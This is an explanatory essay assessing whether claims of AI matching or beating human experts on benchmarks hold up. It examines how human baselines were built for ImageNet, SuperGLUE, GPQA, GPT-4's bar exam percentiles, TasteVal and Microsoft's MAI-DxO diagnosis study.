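# Are claims that AI matches or beats human experts on benchmarks valid?

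## What a claim of expert parity says and how it is produced

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and, less often, with people. When a system's score at least matches that of human specialists, its developers or the press may claim expert parity, meaning that the AI performs at least as well as the experts. OpenAI made this claim about GPT-4 and the American bar exam in 2023, and Microsoft researchers made it about difficult medical diagnoses in 2025. Similar claims now cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming.

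Benchmarks have shaped AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the AI methods of the day could not beat simple statistics. The poor result helped cause a long decline in interest and funding. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and set off the deep-learning boom. Technology executives now also cite benchmark scores to shareholders. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes them reporting their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

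### From item set to headline

The first step is to decide what to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon". Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

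The next step is choosing the items, which are the individual questions or cases in a benchmark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to choose tasks that are text-only, easy to grade, and doable by an expert in several hours. Each requirement has a practical reason but excludes some of what experts do, such as work that needs a laboratory, takes three months, or produces results whose quality two specialists would dispute. The approach also depends on experts still outperforming AI models, so a human lead at release is partly a result of how the makers chose the tasks. Epoch AI considers the approach obsolete because models now do so well on these benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish between them.

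People and models then answer the questions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, went through the whole sequence in about two years. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the benchmark appeared in late 2023, experts with doctoral-level training scored 65%, or 74% after its makers discounted mistakes that the experts themselves identified. The best model scored 39%. The models then improved, while the human score stayed the same. A human baseline, the score that people obtain on a benchmark, is usually measured once, and developers keep comparing each new model with that score.

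By 2025, AI scores had overtaken the experts'. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports a mean accuracy of 93% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, against 81.2% for the expert validators. The chapter's list of highlights opens by describing AI capability as "surpassing human-level performance". That description omits the multiple-choice format and the particular experts and questions behind the two percentages.

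### Three claims of rising strength

"AI beats experts at graduate-level science" can carry three quite different claims, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest is a *test claim*: this system outscored these people on these items under these conditions. To support it, researchers have to report who the people were and how many took part, what time, tools and attempts each side had, and how they scored the answers. They also have to show that the gap is larger than chance would produce and that the questions were not in the model's training data. For example, Stanford HAI reports that human experts working under a 15-minute limit reached 53.7% accuracy on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about very long documents, while the best model reached 57.7%. This result does not support a claim that the model outscores experts without that time limit.

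Some test claims are very solid. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think won a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 of 42 points. The problems were new that year, and the system worked within the time limit for human contestants. Margondai and colleagues give this result more weight than most other reported victories because the competition's officials certified the score, while most of the others were announced by the companies that built the systems. The human contestants are secondary-school pupils, though, so ranking the system against research mathematicians requires evidence from research rather than the medal alone.

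A *skill claim* is the stronger claim that the system outperforms experts in general at this kind of task. To support it, the experts tested must represent their profession and the test items must represent the kind of task, so researchers have to define both populations and sample from them. The result should also hold with new items and other experts.

The strongest claim is a *job claim*, that the system can do the experts' work. A benchmark item states the problem and usually has a known answer, whereas in a job, working out what the problem is can be most of the labour. Evidence for a job claim has to cover the range of tasks in the occupation, show the reliability the occupation demands, and count the effort of instructing the system and checking its output. OpenAI's GDPval provides some of this evidence. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks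 from 44 occupations, each requiring a product such as a document, and graded the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. Margondai and colleagues trust the trend, a rough tripling of this share between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models, more than the share itself. They also object to the widely repeated claim that models finish such tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper, because it covers only the cost of running the model and leaves out specifying, verifying and integrating the work.

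### Construct validity and external validity

Psychologists have long had names for the two gaps between these claims, and a multiple-choice driving theory test illustrates both. *Construct validity* is how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure, here knowledge of the rules of the road. A candidate who has memorised a leaked answer key can pass without that knowledge. *External validity* is how far a result holds outside the test. A candidate who knows every rule may still drive badly, which is why licensing authorities also require a practical test.

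The theory test works reasonably well as one part of a driving licence because human candidates can be assumed to recognise a cyclist and turn a wheel. The same mark from a language model supports a smaller inference because those abilities can't be assumed. A model can also do well at one task and poorly at another, even when people who can do the first can usually do the second. According to Stanford HAI, in March 2026 the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got about half of them right, compared with roughly 90% for people, some months after a model had won gold in olympiad mathematics.

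A claim about skill requires the benchmark to measure that skill (construct validity), and benchmarks can fail to do so in ways that no human exam would reveal. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites fine-tuned models that reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. The exact mechanism is unknown, but according to the paper, the selected questions very likely contained some language pattern that the models exploited. A high score on such questions is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

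Exams written for people can omit tasks that language models do badly. The AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, with which language models have struggled.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to a broader inference, from performance on one dataset to "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general. They argue that any dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context, so it cannot represent a general ability, however useful it may be for other purposes. The objection is strongest against labels such as "reasoning" or "intelligence" and much weaker against narrow ones, since a well-drawn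 sample of questions on income tax can represent that subject.

Poor construct validity can also make a model look worse than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model that knows the answer can lose the point for a formatting error. They recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

### How often researchers measure people at all

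In their review, Bean and colleagues also recorded how often articles that introduce benchmarks give a human baseline. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing up to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts recorded a human baseline in 146 entries (32.4%) and none in 305 (the entries slightly outnumber the articles). For about two-thirds of the benchmarks, anyone who later writes that AI has passed human level must take the human score from another source or assume one.

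Evidence for the stronger claims is even rarer. The reviewers found 23 cases in which authors compared their benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, 119 in which they judged the benchmark itself realistic, and 308 with no such comparison. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores.

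Reviewers also used the codebook to record whether an article's claims stay within the scope of its own definition of what it measures. They answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. This suggests that most of the overreach in parity claims happens after publication, when other people use the numbers. However, the definitions themselves can be loose, since nearly half of those given concern a contested concept.

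These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review or that appear in specialist journals, including medical ones. Many parity claims come from these sources.

### What a score can carry

Even when a benchmark has a careful human baseline, comparing a model with it means comparing two absolute scores, and Hardt argues that absolute scores are the part of a benchmark result that carries over least well to other datasets. Model rankings do replicate. Systems that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, generally did better on ImageNet too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images as unlike ImageNet as they could make it except in size. When they trained the main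 ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. But the accuracies changed from one dataset to the next, even between similar ones.

In the best-known case of this effect, Recht and colleagues assembled fresh test images for ImageNet in 2019. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate*.

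That helps anyone choosing between two models, but not anyone comparing a model with a person. *Position* (2025), a paper against testing AI with exams made for people, accepts Hardt's case for rankings but notes that it holds only when the models have trained on the same data and face related tasks. A human expert does not meet that condition. The models' lead over the experts on GPQA Diamond was 11.8 points, about the size of the ImageNet drop. If fresh questions lowered the models' scores by that much and left the experts' scores unchanged, the lead would disappear. This doesn't show that GPQA scores would fall, and the experts might also lose points on new questions, but it does show why a skill claim needs a second set of questions and why a lead of 40 points is safer than a lead of 10. *Position* goes further and calls specific accuracy numbers "essentially meaningless", which is too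 strong for a gap as large as 40 points.

Hardt thinks language models have made benchmark results harder to interpret. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so outsiders can't tell how much a model's training has prepared it for a particular test. He compares this to testing two students when the weaker one has crammed. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, which makes the ranking among models fair but doesn't fix the comparison with people. Rankings have also become less stable because popular benchmarks now combine many tasks into one table, where adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders. Hardt still thinks benchmarks have some worth, reasoning that if progress in AI is real, the competitions that drove it must have worked in some sense. In Quanta Magazine's summary of his view, benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but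 not unfixable".

### How baselines lose their labels

Once a human baseline exists, others copy it and tend to leave out the description of the people it came from. A chart in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index chapter plots eleven benchmarks against a single horizontal line marked "human baseline". For each benchmark, the AI Index team expresses the best model's score in a given year as a percentage of the human score, so 105% means 5% better than the humans. The chapter and Stanford HAI's web summary give the raw figures for three of the eleven. Dividing those figures gives the last two columns of the table.

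| Benchmark | What the 100% line stands for | Top model score in the chapter | Share of baseline | Highest share possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Expert validators, 81.2% | 93.0% | 115% | 123% |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | Best human expert, 88.6% | 88.2% | just under 100% | 113% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | Human baseline, 72.35% | 66.3% | 92% | 138% |

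The same line on the chart thus represents a group of validators on GPQA and the best expert on MMMU. A model that matches the best expert on MMMU has met a higher standard than one that beats the GPQA validators, yet the chart places it lower. How far a score can rise above the line also varies, because a perfect score is 123% on one benchmark and 138% on another. The chart fairly shows how fast scores have risen, but not in which field AI is furthest ahead of people.

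Margondai and colleagues chart six pairs of human and AI scores. The human figures include scores from doctors working without search engines and from science experts with doctoral-level training. They also include two unmeasured values of 100%, because Margondai and colleagues assume that people can do every office task in a simulated company and every household chore. A note under the chart explains this and warns against comparing across rows. The two scores within a row may not be comparable either. For GPQA, the chart compares the experts' 65% from the original study with 87.7% for OpenAI's o3, which is a score on the Diamond subset. That gives the model a lead of almost 23 points, but its lead over the validators' 81.2% on the same subset is only 6.5 points. The model scores higher in both comparisons, so the test claim holds, but the size of the lead depends on which group of humans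 is used.

A score measured relative to a human baseline can be reported without that qualifier. Stanford HAI's chapter states that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for AI to repair, rose from about 60% to "close to 100%" within a year. The "close to 100%" figure comes from the chapter's chart, where 100% means the human baseline. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported a jump in performance "from 60 to nearly 100 percent", which most readers will take to mean that AI repaired almost every fault. The best model on the February 2026 leaderboard reproduced in the chapter repaired 76.8%.

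## Who the human experts are and how their score is obtained

A "human baseline" is the score of a particular group of people. To obtain it, the benchmark's makers must decide whom to recruit, how to check their expertise, which items to give them, how much to pay them, how many people to test, and how to combine their answers into one score. Any of these choices can change the human score by more than the AI's lead in many announced wins over humans.

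*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, covers most of these choices. Under the standard, developers state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers must also justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model, and if they tested no people, they must explain why. Few of the best-known baselines came with this much information.

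### From ImageNet to GPQA

The human error rate for ImageNet, 5.1%, came from one person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues reported that this researcher practised on 500 images and then classified 1,500 test images. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among five guesses. Another annotator, with less practice, classified 258 images and got 12% wrong. In 2015 Microsoft researchers announced that their network had surpassed human-level performance with an error rate of 4.94%, about 0.16 percentage points lower than the well-practised annotator's. Google's network had already beaten the less practised annotator in 2014, with an error rate of 6.7%.

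Shankar and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), put the date when models matched humans much later. In a year-long experiment, they trained five people to label images and accepted more than one correct label when a picture showed several things. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. The five also did as well on new images as on the original ones, while the models did worse on the new ones.

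Language benchmarks used larger groups of people, but few of them were relevant experts. SQuAD is a set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles. SuperGLUE is a collection of language tasks. Models scored nearly 20 points below people when it was released, according to *SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper that introduced it. By 2023, seven systems ranked above the human entry on its leaderboard. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced where the human scores came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*.

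The first version of SQuAD paid online workers $9 an hour and advised them to complete five questions in two minutes. It then treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and marked it against the other workers' answers. A worker who highlighted a slightly different but sensible stretch of text could lose points, so the method probably understates how well people read.

SuperGLUE's makers tested people on six of its ten tasks and took the other four scores from older papers, each with its own method:

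| SuperGLUE task | Who answered | Pay per hour | How the answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context (same meaning or not?) | Annotators who were not lexicographers | Not given | Mean of four sets of 100 items |
| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | Four native speakers | Not given | Majority vote |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | Hired annotators who passed a qualifying test | $17 | Majority vote of five |
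| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 2,257 online workers | $3.60 | Not given |
| The six other tasks | Online workers at or above the median in a trial | $23.75 | Majority vote of five |

The people and the systems also often answered different items. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people were scored on 100 questions and the systems on 3,245. Cowley and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine comparison studies*, recommend giving both sides the same trials and following the ordinary practices of psychological research. On seven of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, the two sides did not get the same trials.

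Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered some human scores, for example on ReCoRD, where the best system beat humans by almost five points. This is plausible but untested, since nobody gave the same items to better-paid workers. Their evidence of errors in the answer keys is firmer. In one MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. They also gave six Word in Context items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen, and most participants disagreed with the official answer on three of them. Six items are too few to show how common such errors are, but a person loses points for each one, whereas a model trained on similar data can learn to reproduce them.

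An earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, tried to remove doubtful items by keeping only those on which five annotators agreed. On average, this raised human scores by more than three points relative to the systems' scores. Part of that gain is automatic, because a question that five people answer alike tends to be easy for people. However, on some tasks the systems scored lower on the agreed items than on the full set, which suggests that the filter did more than select easy questions. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence either that language models were superhuman or that people were still better.

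GPQA was a clear improvement because it matched specialists to science questions in their own field. But it selected the questions in its Diamond subset largely by whether the expert validators had answered them correctly and non-experts had not, so the validators' 81.2% on that subset is partly a result of the selection. When OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates in 2024, they scored 69.7% on the same subset. The 11.5-point gap between the two groups of experts is about as large as the best 2025 model's lead over the validators, so "PhD level" covers a wide range of scores.

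Matching experts to questions is harder when the questions span a whole profession. A physicist may know little more organic chemistry than any other educated person, and the 21 physicians in Microsoft's diagnosis study were generalists who faced cases from many specialties.

### The mean, the best person and the panel

Suppose that five people each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. Their mean score is 80%. If the makers take the majority answer to each question instead, the panel is right whenever at least three of the five are right:

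10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

An AI system that scores 90% beats the average member of this group but scores below the group's majority vote. Voting helps real panels less than this because people share misconceptions, but it still raises their scores. SuperGLUE's human baseline mixes the two methods, with a mean of 80% on Word in Context and a majority vote of 93.6% on RTE. Some of that difference must come from the voting.

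Reporting the best person's result also raises the human score, and raises it more when more people take part. If twenty equally able people with a true level of 80% each answer 100 questions, the best of them will score about 87% by luck alone. A paper that reports the best expert's score should therefore also state how many experts took the test.

Which human score to use depends on the claim. The mean suits a claim about the typical practitioner, provided the people tested are typical. A panel suits work that teams already do together, such as deciding on treatment for a cancer patient. A claim that AI is superhuman should be tested against the best people available, as when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Declerck and colleagues contrast that match with language benchmarks, whose makers often estimated the human level loosely and then treated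 it as an established standard. They recommend publishing each person's answers so that others can work out the mean score, the best score and the majority answer.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When thousands of people already take a test, researchers don't need to recruit experts, but they still have to choose the reference group, the people against whom a percentile is computed. GPT-4's bar exam result is the best-documented example of how much that choice matters.

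Many American states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam. It is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version with 298 points, a score around the top 10% of test takers. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the test, report 297 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). A press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech (*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, 2023), went beyond exam scores to job performance, presenting the result as proof that AI can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

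Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of GPT-4's bar exam percentile. The exam's makers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for this one in its technical report, though it described its percentiles in general as conservative. In a footnote to their draft, Katz and colleagues mentioned a chart from a recent sitting of the exam. The charts easiest to find online were from Illinois, whose February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

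February is an unusual month for the exam because most people who sit it then have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The state's pass rate in 2023 was 43% in February and 68% in July. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's position against other groups:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
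|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th (48th in the abstract) | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row. The Illinois rows come from the state's charts, and the others come from Martínez's model of test-takers' scores. The official mean for first-time takers is 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the essays to match, so Martínez doubled that figure to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He assumed a bell-shaped distribution and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed scores below 270, the most common pass mark.

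In his model, 31 of every 100 first-time takers score below 270 and fail, and 62 score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore scores higher than 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. The 48th percentile in the article's abstract, which other writers often repeat, is the value his table gives for a score of 300.

The estimate of GPT-4's essay percentile among those who passed is less reliable. Martínez assumed that everyone with an essay score below 135 failed, although a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. He acknowledges that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors in the two halves of the exam to cancel out. For the essays, the assumption probably understates GPT-4's percentile, because it excludes people who passed despite poor essays. The true figure may be nearer the 20th percentile than the 15th, which is still low.

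None of these groups consists of practising lawyers, and none had much reason to aim for a high mark, since a licence requires only a pass. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares the candidates to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and so never train to run it faster. If candidates had needed 298 points, they might have prepared differently, so even the July percentile could overstate the model's performance.

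Other evidence favours GPT-4. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, against 75.7% in the original study. Its accuracy rose to 79.5%, the 87th percentile among first-time takers, when he added worked examples to the instructions. It fell to 70.9%, the 64th percentile, when he told it only to answer the question. Most of the improvement over GPT-3.5, the previous model, also remains after his correction. Among first-time takers, GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 was at the 62nd.

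### The dispute over the essays

GPT-4's score of 298 is less certain than it looks in the percentile tables, because 140 of those points come from essays that no bar examiner marked. Two members of the research team, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on a mark for each essay. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers", which are real candidates' answers that state bars publish as examples.

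Martínez objects that nobody knows what marks those sample answers received. Official graders train, mark a common set of 30 essays until their marks agree, and then work from a detailed point sheet for each question. The research team did none of this, and its two graders knew which answers came from GPT-4. If GPT-4's true essay score were nine points lower, its essays would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time takers.

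Katz and colleagues also didn't convert marks to points the way examiners do. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6, which is 70%, and so credited it with 70% of the available points (84 of 120 for the essays and 56 of 80 for the practical tasks). Examiners scale essay marks to the distribution of multiple-choice scores, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how well other candidates wrote that day. The direct conversion could have helped or hurt GPT-4.

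Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, but say that they marked conservatively, that outside colleagues who graded samples gave equal or higher marks, and that they published the answers for anyone to read. The claim in their title, that GPT-4 passes the bar exam, is well supported. With 157 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed 113 of the 200 writing points to reach 270, and they had given it 140. Martínez agrees that the marking would have to be wildly wrong to turn the pass into a fail.

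Their defence of the percentile is weaker. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative. They had set aside GPT-4's high essay scores, they argued, and had used results from before the pandemic, when law students had probably learned more. Neither point deals with the repeat takers, who account for most of the drop from the 90th percentile to the 68th. OpenAI declined to comment on the published re-analysis, according to Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*

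### What a careful baseline takes

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) has a baseline that avoids most of these faults. The benchmark measures the ability to design informative experiments on a given problem and draw the right conclusions from the results, which is one part of what AI researchers call taste. It has eight unpublished tasks in machine learning. In a sample task left out of the test, the researcher must choose the best training text for a small language model from a large, messy pool of web pages in nine languages.

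The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words instead of writing the code. The same AI coding agent carries out the experiments for everyone, without being told whether a human or a model is giving the instructions. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 processor or 120 hours of elapsed time.

For the baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their task, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant research and writing a short review. At least two experts attempted every task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the median expert worked 67 hours. An average attempt cost $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour, compared with the $9 an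 hour that SQuAD's workers earned.

The human baseline is the best human attempt at each task, while each model's result is an average over six attempts. This favours the humans, so a model's win is more convincing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best experts to reach a comparable result (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37), and its final scores were about 14% higher. Its attempts cost $282 on average. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.0 were also ahead of the experts, but their intervals include a tie.

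Even this baseline has weaknesses. There were 24 attempts at eight tasks, so "the best expert" on each task is the best of about three. The intervals treat that person's performance as fixed, so they don't reflect the chance that three other specialists would have done better or worse. The experts also seem to have learned the procedure as they went. An automatic monitor rejected between five and six of their proposals per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with about one proposal for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. The rate at which it rejected the experts' proposals fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing. Rejections used no computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not see them as clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back.

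A bigger limit is that every task came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0 fell from slightly above the experts to about half their level. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score visible. But research often lacks such a score, and TasteVal does not test how well a model chooses which problem to work on. The result supports a claim about designing experiments for well-defined problems, and it is much stronger evidence for that claim than a win over anonymous online workers would be.

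### Problems the whole profession had left open

Nobody needs to recruit experts for comparison when an AI system solves a problem that an entire profession has failed to solve. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Questions about pay, effort and sample size don't arise, because generations of the best mathematicians had tried to settle it and had strong incentives to succeed.

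Five months earlier, humans had won a test of research mathematics called First Proof. *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) reports that the organisers collected ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published, so the models could not have seen the solutions. Anonymous experts in each field graded the answers. The four entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and systems from groups at UCLA, Princeton and ETH Zurich. None matched the standard of a top mathematician, and some answers included false statements even though the systems had been instructed to check their references. Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos did not take part, because the organisers could not verify that they would work without human help.

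The two results are compatible, partly because AI improved between June and November and partly because the choice of problems fixed the human score in advance. First Proof used only problems that someone had already solved, so the human score was perfect before the test began. That score combines the work of ten separate specialists or teams, each working on a problem of their own choosing for as long as they needed. A single mathematician given all ten would probably have failed at several. On famous open problems, the human score is zero by definition, because a problem counts as open only while every human attempt has failed.

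Successes picked out afterwards can still prove something important. One correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to show that people working with AI can reach results that people alone had not, and to refute the idea that AI systems can only repeat what is in their training data. The strength of such evidence depends on how hard people had already tried to solve the problem. In May 2026 an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some old problems stay open mainly because few people work on them, but the Riemann hypothesis is not one of these.

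A list of successes omits the problems that the same systems attempted and failed to solve. Without knowing how many there were, nobody can work out a success rate, predict the result on the next problem, or compare the AI with a mathematician who solves modest problems every month. The phrase "produced with AI" also doesn't specify how much of the work people did, which First Proof's rules were meant to settle. A fairer measure would fix a list of open problems in advance, record every attempt along with the human help it received, and count how many each side solves by a set date.

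## Whether people and AI worked under the same conditions

A comparison between well-chosen experts and an AI system also depends on the time, tools, information, interface and number of attempts each side gets. A test can be unfair even when both sides follow the same rules, because a rule can restrict one side far more than the other. For example, a ban on reference books has little effect on a model trained on much of the medical literature, and a ten-minute limit has little effect on a system that answers in one minute.

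### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis study

One of the best-known results in which AI outperformed doctors raises nearly all of these issues. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

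One diagnostic benchmark uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and too little oxygen in his blood. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

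Another language model, the gatekeeper, answers the requests. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, but releases a finding only when a player asks for it specifically. It refuses vague orders such as "blood work" and does not interpret results. If a player orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result without labeling it as invented. In early trials it had replied "Not Available" to such orders, which showed players that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

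MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the costs. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, which also runs on o3, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and confirmed the poisoning for $795. The most accurate version has several of these panels work on each case separately, and a final panel picks the best diagnosis.

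The human side consisted of 21 generalists from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. The two sides worked under these conditions:

| Condition | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The 56 most recent | All 304 |
| Search engines, books, other AI | Forbidden | Not among the permitted actions |
| Colleagues | None | Five roles played by one model; several panels in the most accurate version |
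| Requests per turn | One | Up to five questions or three tests |
| Time | No limit; 11.8 minutes per case on average | Not given |
| Average cost of visits and tests | $2,963 | About $2,400 (cheaper version) or $7,184 (most accurate version) |
| Correct diagnoses | 19.9% | 79.9% (cheaper version) or 85.5% (most accurate version) |

The mismatch in cases probably did not help the AI. Microsoft's developers set aside the 56 recent cases until they had finished the system, and most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems tended to do better on these cases than on the full set, and one version of MAI-DxO got 83.9% of them right. Batching requests made no difference to accuracy either. When Nori and colleagues made MAI-DxO send one request at a time, it scored the same 83.9% and spent less.

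No physician scored above 41%, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 49.3% without MAI-DxO's help and spent less on tests.

The physicians' pace is harder to judge. They had no time limit and chose to spend an average of 11.8 minutes per case, but Microsoft had encouraged speed by asking them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 difficult cases each, which took about seven hours. People, unlike algorithms, tire over such a session, as Cowley and colleagues point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*.

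### Search, books and colleagues

Nori and colleagues had a good reason to forbid search engines, because the cases are online and a physician could have found the published answer. Some search engines also now show AI-written summaries that might suggest a diagnosis. The researchers also wanted to measure what physicians can do by themselves. King and Nori call this a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

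The ban prevented leaked answers, but it also removed textbooks and colleagues. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that doctors had raised "tough questions" about the result, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge the main objections. In practice, physicians look things up, consult one another and use AI, and a generalist who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist. According to King and Nori, these cases often take several specialists to solve. The 19.9% therefore measures what a generalist can work out alone. With all its usual resources, the profession would score close to 100% on the same cases, because the test's answers came from doctors who had those resources.

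It is unclear how much of the gap the restrictions explain. A different set-up produced a much smaller gap. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists a study in which 20 internal medicine physicians worked on 302 cases from the same journal series. Their lists of up to ten diseases included the correct diagnosis in 44.4% of cases, compared with 59.1% for an older Google model. The model led by about 15 points, while the cheaper version of MAI-DxO led by 60. But the physicians in that study could both read a full summary of each case and name ten diseases, so the difference can't be attributed to any single condition.

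The five roles that MAI-DxO simulates account for only a small part of its lead over the physicians. All five draw on the same model's knowledge, and o3 already scored 78.6% with a simple prompt. Running several panels in parallel raised MAI-DxO's accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%, so a single panel keeps nearly all of the lead. Nobody knows how much the physicians would have gained from consulting each other. About 14 of them diagnosed each of the 56 cases separately, so the data could show how accurate a vote would have been, but a vote is a poor substitute for discussion when only one physician in five is right.

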